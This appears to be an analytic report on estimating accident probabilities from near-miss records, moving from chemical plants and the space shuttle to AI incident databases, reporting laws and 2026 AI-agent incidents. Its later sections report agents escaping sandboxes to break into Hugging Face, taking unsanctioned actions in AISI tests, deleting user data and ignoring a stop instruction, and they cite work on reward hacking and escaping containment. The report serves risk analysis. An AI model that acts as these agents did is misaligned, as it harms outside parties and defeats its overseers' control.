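*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) identifies two kinds of information that could help estimate the share of events reported: an informative prior for that share, or some counts that are known to be complete. A plant could get both from a short study like the Dutch one. If engineers start with every share equally likely and then learn that staff would have reported 3 of 33 events, the share has a 90% probability of lying between about 4% and 21%. Forty reports of that kind would then mean somewhere between 190 and 970 events,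 which is a wide range but is based on evidence from the plant.

Automatic detection is another source of complete counts. Tamuz notes that it counts events more reliably than people but reveals less about their causes. An engineer with neither source can give a range instead of a prior. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the fraction of incidents that go unreported. If staff might be leaving out 0% to 80% of near misses, 40 reports mean between 40 and 200 near misses.

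Reporting often depends on severity, and a correction can account for this. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, assumed that the severity of car crashes, measured by the change in speed, follows an exponential distribution, and that the chance of a report rises with severity along an S-shaped curve. Fitting both curves to rear-end crashes that caused only property damage, he estimated that about 77% were missing from the data. Severe crashes, which people usually report, determine the exponential curve, which then predicts the number of mild ones, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape being right. An engineer could measure an upset's severity by the number of barriers it defeated, but would have to assume a shape for that too.

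### Records of a plant that has since changed

A failure usually leads to a repair, so the record describes faults that the plant may no longer have. In the worked year, the first response failed on 4 of 20 demands, which gave an estimate of 16.7%. Suppose a mislabelled display caused two of the failures, and the engineers have since corrected it. If they recount those two as successes, the estimate falls to 10%. But if they do this after every repair, no failures will remain in the count, and the estimate will keep falling however badly the operators perform.

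A compromise is to count a repaired failure as a fraction of a failure. If repairs of this kind work seven times in ten, each of the two failures counts as 0.3, and the estimate is 12%. The fraction is a judgement, and engineers who have just made a repair may be too confident that it worked.

The space shuttle shows how uneven the effect of repairs can be. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a risk model from the end of the programme to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. It then changed in steps. The redesign after the loss of Challenger in 1986 cut the risk by about 40%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external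 tank, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%.

An engineer who suspects gradual change can fit a trend, such as the power law from Halim's study of offshore fires, where a value of b below 1 means that events are becoming rarer. For n events at times t₁, t₂ and so on in a record of length T, the usual estimate is

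b = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)],

and the current rate is b × n/T. Suppose a plant had eight upsets in ten years, at 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 2.2, 3.5, 4.6, 6.5 and 9.0 years. The average rate is 0.8 a year. The formula gives b = 0.68 and a current rate of 0.54, which suggests that the plant has improved. However, the 90% interval for b runs from 0.34 to 1.11, so the plant may not have improved at all.

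The trend model also makes the current rate less certain. With eight events, the relative error is about 35% for a constant rate (1/√n) and about 50% with a trend (√(2/n)), the same as for a constant rate estimated from four events. The shape of the curve can also be wrong. Benjamin and colleagues' smooth curve for the shuttle falls by about a third over the first 25 flights, a period in which Hamlin found almost no improvement.

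Discounting old data requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. If the engineers multiply both parameters of the gamma distribution by 0.8 each year before adding the new counts, the record never carries more weight than five years of data (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). At 0.8 upsets a year, the estimate rests on about four events, so the relative uncertainty is again about 50%. After a sudden change in the plant, about half of the error remains three years later. A factor of 0.5 would cut the remaining error to an eighth, but the estimate would rest on fewer than two events.

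If the plant is wearing out, an undiscounted record understates the current risk. When the rate of upsets rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 a year over ten years, the average is 0.6, a quarter below the current rate. Discounting corrects part of this error for upsets, but it does little for a barrier that rarely has to act. After ten years without a demand, the interlock's Beta(1, 99) prior would carry the weight of about 11 demands instead of 100. Its mean would still be 1%, although nobody had checked the interlock for corrosion in that time. Discounting makes the engineers less sure of the old estimate, but only a test or an inspection can show that the interlock has deteriorated.

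### Accidents that are not in the tree

An accident path missing from the event tree has, in effect, a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero however many near misses engineers enter. A near miss can reveal the missing path, as the National Academy of Engineering notes, but someone has to recognise it and add it to the tree.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much risk the early shuttle models would have missed. They started from Hamlin's analysis, which put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. They recalculated the risk as if the two shuttle accidents had never happened, by resetting the probabilities of debris striking the orbiter during ascent and of a solid rocket motor failing. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Before the 87th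 flight, it was still about three times what such an analysis would have found. Analysts' real forecasts over the life of the programme ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

These hindsight figures are uncertain too. The first 24 flights all landed safely, which had only about a 12% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight. So the early risk may have been lower than Hamlin's estimate. But the comparison includes only dangers known by the end of the programme, and there may have been others.

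Other technologies show a similar gap. Three commercial reactors had suffered core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one in 5,000, four times the frequency estimated in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known kind of accident, because the study had not modelled what went wrong at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Three events is a small sample, but if the study's figure had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, find that new rockets have failed much more often on early flights than risk models predicted. They explain that the models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early faults.

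Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for unknown causes to the calculated risk of a new system. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk if the technology is familiar and time pressure is mild. It is about four times that risk for new technology under significant time pressure when safety does not come first, and up to nine times in extreme cases. A system needs no margin if it has completed at least 125 cycles of operation and its risk is levelling off. Most of the evidence for these figures comes from rockets, so applying them to a chemical plant is a guess.

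Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the margin inside the model. They add an "unknown causes" branch to the fault tree, joined to the known causes by an OR gate. If the total failure probability is P_T and the known causes account for P_K, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K),

assuming that known and unknown causes act independently. In their example, the known causes give 10% and the analysts believe the total is about 30%, so the unknown branch gets about 22%. With full distributions instead of single values, the mean is 23%. They also describe how to revise the belief about the total, using an estimate of how much of the risk the analysts usually manage to identify.

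The belief about the total has to come from outside the tree. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers nearly always have one, because most systems resemble earlier ones. Rockets, for example, have historically not failed much less often than once in 200 launches, so nobody should expect a new one to fail less than once in 500. This argument is weaker for a technology with no close predecessors, and unknown causes are likely to matter most for such a technology.

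The unknown branch reduces how much near misses change the estimated accident rate. Suppose the engineers assign the reactor's unknown branch 0.004 accidents a year, four times the 0.001 from the known paths. In the worked year, near misses raised the known part from 0.001 to 0.0043. The unknown part hardly moves, so the total rises from 0.005 to 0.0083, an increase of two-thirds instead of more than fourfold. Only years without an accident provide evidence about the unknown branch, and they lower its estimate slowly. If its prior is a gamma distribution equivalent to half an accident in 125 years, thirty safe years lower the estimate from 0.004 to 0.0032.

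If poor management makes both known and unknown failures more likely, near misses are also evidence about the unknown branch. Everett and Dezfuli consider this possibility but note that the strength of the link is hard to determine without details of the system. The engineers would have to choose a correlation, as with the copulas.

### Reading a near miss as proof of safety

People who see a near miss often conclude that the system works. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses tended to make riskier choices. An article from Engineers Ireland connects their research with outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out, and the normalisation of deviance, in which a fault that once caused concern comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed. For example, NASA designed the shuttle's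 heat shield on the assumption that debris would never hit it, but came to treat damage from foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

Under Bayes' theorem, a safe landing after a foam strike justifies some reassurance, but much less than people take from it. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that foam strikes are harmless and that one in ten destroys the orbiter. A safe landing after a strike is certain in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so each one multiplies the odds of the dangerous case by only 0.9. It would take 28 such landings to bring the probability of the dangerous case below 5%. If the dangerous case were that one strike in a hundred destroys the orbiter, it would take 293, more than twice as many flights as the shuttle made.

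The foam record can also be used to update the risk per flight, which depends on how often foam comes off as well as how dangerous each loss is. Suppose the engineers' prior for the chance that lost foam destroys the orbiter is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, and 65 flights then lose foam and land safely. The estimate falls to 1.3%, so the managers were right that each loss was less dangerous than they might have feared. But if foam comes off on four flights in five, the risk is still about 1 in 90 per flight. That is about a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that designers would have estimated from the same prior if they had expected to lose foam once in 1,000 flights.

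The article recommends that engineers write down how a system should perform and investigate any departure from it, whatever the outcome. Its example is the Toyota Camry, which got a new acceleration system in 2001. Acceleration complaints rose from under 10% of all complaints about the car in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009, while the figure for the Honda Accord typically stayed below 10%. Publicity may have prompted some of the complaints, as it can with near-miss reports, but the comparison with the Accord would have justified an investigation years before the fatal crash in 2009.

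## What records of AI incidents and near misses exist?

AI systems have no shared equivalent of a refinery's alarm log, which records every upset whether or not anybody thinks it worth reporting. Most public records of AI failures come from news stories, and the laws that require companies to report incidents are new and narrow. The closest thing to an alarm log is a few tests on AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

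### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, takes submissions from anyone who has a news story, court filing or other public document. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors must identify a specific event and judge that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They need only one adequate source and do not investigate whether the allegation is true. Reports of the same event share one entry.

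The AI Incident Database has more than doubled in about two years. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a little over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database's *Large language model developers* listing now includes an entry numbered 1783.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection with almost no human editing. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor's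 website, *AIM*, listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, or about 33 more a day.

The third collection, presented in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, is a tracker in which a language model sorts 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. Adding the tracker's total to the database's would count the same events twice.

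Severity is hard to grade from such reports. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every classification after the team rewrote its instructions. But the team wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result might not hold for others. The NRC can rank reactor events by the probability of core damage that a risk model gives each one, whereas ranking AI incidents depends on readers who often disagree.

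### What the collections treat as a near miss

The AI Incident Database includes near misses, which it calls near harms, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot behaving dangerously counts as a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. In one recent entry, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving fluids that might have been harmful, but a clinician reportedly prevented it.

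This rule excludes cases where the barriers that developers build into their systems worked. If a robot's automatic cut-out worked 99 times and failed once, the database might show only the failure. Under the same rule, editors normally exclude errors that stay within testing, and attacks that have been demonstrated but not used on a real target. They can record these as "issues", a separate category for hazards that have not yet led to an event.

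The OECD's category of hazards is broader, but most of its entries aren't near misses either. Of the 16 entries at the top of the OECD's list in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards. Four of these reported warnings or debates, including a bank chief executive's remarks about job losses. Two described military plans for drones and robots, and one described a simulation. The only near miss was a case in Argentina, where police raided the home of a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack, after an alert from the FBI.

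The automatic sorting also misclassifies events. In December the OECD classed a British test as an incident, although the company network that OpenAI's models broke into was simulated. The same entry covered real attacks on the Canadian government's computers, which also have their own entry. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to create a second entry for it. An analyst would have to read the entries one by one to compile a list of distinct events.

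### What the growth in entries measures

TIME wrote in January 2026 that reports of malicious use of AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Part of this rise is probably a real increase in harm, because tools for faking voices and videos have improved and more people have them. But the number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm reaches the press. If use doubled and the press covered twice as large a share of the harm, reports would rise fourfold with no change in the danger per use.

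The number of entries also depends on where the editors search. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase. Reports of faked election videos there led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to interpret such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the events also happened years before they were added, including a scam from 2020 and a wrongful arrest from 2021.

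Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. One covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another covers a single phone call in which scammers imitated a woman's daughter. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to create an entry for every post or target in a coordinated campaign. That makes sense for an archive, but it means the number of entries is not a count of failures.

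The OECD's total of AI incidents and hazards keeps rising, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the trend depends on the choice of denominator. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes, some of which have grown as a share of the coverage while others have shrunk. These figures measure press attention. None of the collections includes data on how many people used a system or for how long, and Atherton and McGregor caution against treating incident counts as safety rates without such data.

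### What companies must report

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, because regulators can ask for facts that journalists never learn. So far, these duties mostly cover serious harm.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A near miss does not qualify because the harm must have occurred. Lawmakers have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

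Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the reports cover some events that injure no one. Under the code, reports should also analyze the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and give data on near misses that might be connected to the incident. A near miss alone does not require a report.

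California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The fourth is closer to a near miss and applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

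New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered escaped model weights, failed controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Many near misses would have qualified. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The New York act gives companies 72 hours to report and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

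New York therefore cannot have received any compulsory reports by December 2026. California keeps its reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The EU's reports are also confidential, and the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a list of them. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports, if any, companies have filed, so analysts who want counts have to use companies' voluntary disclosures.

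Self-driving cars have an older and more useful reporting rule. For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing them on public roads to report every time the software gave up control or the safety driver took over, along with the miles driven. These takeovers are mostly near misses, and the mileage measures exposure. Companies objected that the rates were not comparable, since a cautious driver on a busy street will take over more often than a relaxed one on a motorway.

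### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from real systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

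Several barriers failed here, including the sandbox and the separation between agents. The event is a precursor to something worse, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. It could be counted as one event or as 700 failures in 1,200 trials. Counting it as one event is safer because the agents were sharing messages, so their actions were not independent. The OECD's monitor combines the break-in with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft in a single entry.

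It is also unclear whether California's law made the attack reportable. Nobody died, so the attack would have to fall under the fourth kind of incident. That depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code's wording on cyberattacks fits the attack more easily.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, so a public record that ended in June would have shown none of these breaches. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press.

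Agents in ordinary use have done damage with access their users gave them. Atherton lists seven such failures among the entries for February to April. Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and another company's agent deleted a production database while working on a task in a test environment. At Meta, an internal agent reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it. The database also includes an agent that tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails after she had told it to stop.

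These cases show some of what can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported figures that include uneventful runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, so an analyst can estimate how often such runs occur in its tests. The run is a better unit than the action because some runs contained several unsanctioned actions.

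### Which records could support updating?

As with a plant's barriers, an analyst needs the number of demands as well as the number of failures. A record of runs or hours of use can partly substitute for the number of demands. The analyst also needs to know which barrier stopped each event and which version of the model was involved. Compulsory reporting reduces but does not remove the effect of people's willingness to report. The table compares the records on these points.

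| Record | Runs or hours of use | Barrier that stopped the event | Model version | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | no | sometimes, if outside the system | sometimes | no |
| OECD monitor | no | sometimes, in the summary | sometimes | no |
| Reports under the EU code | not required | safeguards that failed | model involved | yes, under the AI Act |
| Reports under SB 53 | not required | not required | not required | yes |
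| California's self-driving tests | miles driven | driver or software | not required | yes |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 122 runs | not in the headline count | not in the headline count | no |

The version matters because developers often replace models. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system from 2022 may have little in common with one sold under the same name in 2026. Combining the two systems' records would be like combining a plant's records from before and after a complete rebuild. A developer could avoid this by reporting separately for each version, but each version would then have fewer runs and failures.

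An incident report under SB 53 must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. This is enough to alert an emergency office, but a regulator who wanted to calculate a failure probability would have to ask the company for nearly all the other data needed.

### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

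*How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposed that AI regulators learn from aviation, where crews report near misses as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and set out the choices a designer must make, including who reports, who receives the reports, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, and whether reporters stay anonymous. A scheme could combine compulsory reports of serious events, as in the nuclear industry, with a confidential voluntary channel for lesser ones, like the one NASA runs for pilots.

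Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public sources on agent incidents leave out the information investigators need most, such as the agent's activity log, its recorded reasoning and the tools it could use. These records usually exist, so an AI company is in a better position than a chemical plant that has to reconstruct what an operator was thinking. In principle, a developer could publish something close to an alarm log, giving the number of runs for each model version, the number in which a monitoring program blocked an action, and the number in which the monitor missed something that staff found later.

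Aviation is an imperfect comparison because air traffic controllers can define a near collision by the distance between two aircraft, and AI has no comparable measure. Even in aviation, the formal definition missed the event over La Guardia. When a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon, a barrier has worked, but requiring a report of every refusal would give the regulator too many reports, most of them uninformative. An AI regulator might receive thousands of reports a year, compared with the NRC's 165 in 2024, and would have no risk model to score them with. Counting events automatically and requiring full reports only for those that got past several safeguards would reduce the workload.

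The incentives to report also differ. NASA's confidential system protects pilots who report their own mistakes, but an AI company that reports a near miss reveals a fault in its own product, possibly while customers are suing it or competitors are looking for an advantage. Confidentiality would encourage companies to report, but would prevent outside researchers from checking their accounts. Publishing details of how an agent escaped its sandbox could also help attackers. The regulator could publish only counts, but the public would then have to trust its classification of the events.

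A scheme of this kind could not count failures that nobody notices. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. If the agents had damaged nothing and left few traces, OpenAI's log might have recorded the test as 1,200 uneventful runs. Before using a developer's count of safe runs, an analyst would need to know how thoroughly the developer had checked them. Outside investigators could help establish this by examining a random sample.

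## Could the same updating give a probability of an AI catastrophe?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and then revised it using a record of near misses, as engineers do for chemical plants. Several groups have built models, some of them Bayesian, of how AI could cause serious harm, but the numbers in these models come mainly from tests and expert judgement. Applying the precursor calculation to the incidents of 2026 gives a usable estimate for the first step of an event tree but almost no information about the last.

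### Published models of AI risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands that span orders of magnitude. Their evidence comes from tests, examination of the model's internals, experience with similar systems and their own reasoning. An engineer can work out how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. Assessors use bands for AI because a neural network does not divide into parts with their own failure rates.

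SaferAI, a research organisation, aims to estimate risk in numbers instead of bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

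The team first estimated these factors without AI, using threat intelligence, past attacks and expert review. For one of the nine models, nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI reached particular scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The team used language models in the role of experts to extend the estimates to the other eight. It represented each attack as a Bayesian network and sampled from it to get a distribution of yearly damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. The simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than the human ones, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of these models, defends the explicit network because it shows where experts disagree and which factor contributes most to the total.

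These models take in new evidence through test scores. If an AI system scores higher, the estimated damage changes, but an attack that a bank stopped halfway would change nothing unless someone revised the factors by hand. Murray and colleagues explain that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes the models hard to validate. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. A numerical forecast can still be proven wrong, so if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals stay the same, its builders know they have to review it.

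Other researchers have recommended updating but have not yet done it. SaferAI's *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk, because analysts can revise their estimates as new behaviours appear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds and describes their use in AI risk management as "underexplored". According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, the main reason for the delay is that these catastrophes have not happened and the near misses that might stand in for them are "not well documented". The paper adds that most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too.

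The work that uses incidents does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates how often self-driving car and deepfake incidents happen. It corrects counts from the AI Incident Database for reporting delays, then divides them by miles driven for self-driving cars and by the estimated number of people using the main open-source deepfake tools. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes how a company could start with a prior probability of harm and refine it as its own incidents accumulate, but illustrates the framework with a single trading failure, at Knight Capital in 2012. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that forecasting from incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

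### An event tree for an AI agent

The published model closest to a plant's event tree comes from Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*. They based it on the Hugging Face attack and gave it five stages: the agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score, escapes its containment, gains usable access to another system, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls. With weak controls, 2.5% of runs ended in an outside incident. The share fell to 1.9% with strong network isolation alone, 1.1% with strong monitoring alone, and 0.3% with strong controls of every kind.

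Ozer and colleagues chose all the inputs and say that the percentages have no meaning outside the model. They trust the ranking of the controls more, because strengthening every control gave the lowest risk in all 300 trials that varied each coefficient by up to 25%. But the ranking nearly follows from the formulas. Every control lowers the risk in the model, and a 25% change can't reverse that, so strengthening all of them at once was bound to give the lowest figure.

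To update the probabilities in a tree, analysts need to be able to count how often each step happens. In the tree below, the initiating event is an unsanctioned action by an agent, and four barriers stand between it and a catastrophe. The last column gives the evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 and described what went wrong in its *Incident Report*.

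| Step | The step fails if | Evidence from the AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | the agent acts outside the scope of its task | 10 of 122 runs |
| Containment | the action reaches outside systems | none, because the testers had allowed internet access |
| Monitoring and response | staff do not stop the agent before it reaches a target | agents reached real people before an alert sounded; staff then ended every run within an hour |
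| Target's defences | the target lets the agent in or runs its code | a software maintainer refused the agent's malicious code |
| Recovery | people cannot limit the damage before it becomes catastrophic | none, because no attack got that far |

### How often does an agent act without permission?

The first step has enough data for the beta formula. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior has the weight of a single run, so the data almost entirely determine the estimate. With 10 failures in 122 runs, the revised estimate is (0.5 + 10)/(1 + 122), or 8.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%.

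That figure averages over seven models. AISI reports that 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that all of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must therefore have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 4.2% |
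| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 1.1% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.5% |

The 8.5% estimate may not be close to the rate of any of the seven models. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts, files and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. If an analyst counted the nine Mythos 5 runs as one event, the overall estimate would drop to about 2%.

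The test conditions limit the estimate further. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI chose most of these conditions to test the models' full capabilities, and says the public cannot get the models in this configuration. The 8.5% therefore applies to seven models attempting two simulated networks under these conditions.

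Task difficulty alone could change the rate a great deal. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from developers' figures that out-of-scope coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they did. Suppose 1% of the tasks a company gives its agents are ones they never solve, and a new project raises this to 10%. At that ratio, the company would see almost four times as much out-of-scope coordination from the same agents.

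A rate per run also depends on how long each run lasts. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts, each of which can end in success, in the agent stopping safely, or in an escape beyond its permitted scope. If the chance of escape is e at each attempt, and the chance that the run ends in any way is h, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing its task at each attempt. It escapes in about 9% of runs if its operators allow ten attempts, and in 50% if they set no limit. If it also has an 8% chance at each attempt of giving up and asking for help, its escape rate without a limit falls to 10%, although its chance of escaping at any one attempt is the same. Readers can therefore learn little about the escape rate under one limit from a test with another, unless the testers publish what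 happened at each attempt.

Bouke also splits e into the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed, the same division as between an initiating event and a barrier. AISI's agents had open internet access and little to block them, so the 8.5% mostly measures how often they tried. A firewall that stopped 99% of these attempts might lower the rate of outside incidents to about 0.1%, although a blocked agent may try again by another route.

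### Why 700 agents are not 700 trials

About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but they were sharing messages, so most of the 700 decisions repeat the same information. Treating the agents as separate trials gives a 58% chance that an agent joins an attack, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 61%, which is too narrow.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 agents count as about ten independent trials, and the interval widens to roughly 30% to 85%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as two. One incident isn't enough to estimate ρ, because that takes several separate groups of agents.

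Even if the 58% were reliable, it would only estimate how likely an agent is to join an attack that others are already planning. The incident counts as only one event when estimating how likely a group is to start an attack, and OpenAI would have to say how many comparable tests passed without one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two incidents into the same failure mode if one specific measure would have detected or prevented both. Cutting off the agents' shared message board might have kept most of the 700 from joining, so by this rule their actions are one failure mode.

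The same problem affects predictions. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping, and a company runs 1,200 of them. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, if the agents are independent, but only 0.1% if they share a weakness such that either all escape or none do. Bouke points out that keeping the agents from communicating does not make them independent, because they may still share a model, an environment and a difficult task.

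### Thirty incidents at the last barrier

The calculation runs into difficulty when estimating the probability that recovery fails. Suppose, for illustration, that companies have recorded 1,000 unsanctioned actions. Thirty got past containment, monitoring and the target's defences, and people limited the damage every time. Two analysts agree on these figures, but one starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior for the probability that recovery fails and the other with Beta(1, 9999).

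| Incidents that recovery contained | Estimate from Beta(1, 9) | Estimate from Beta(1, 9999) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 0.01% | 250 |
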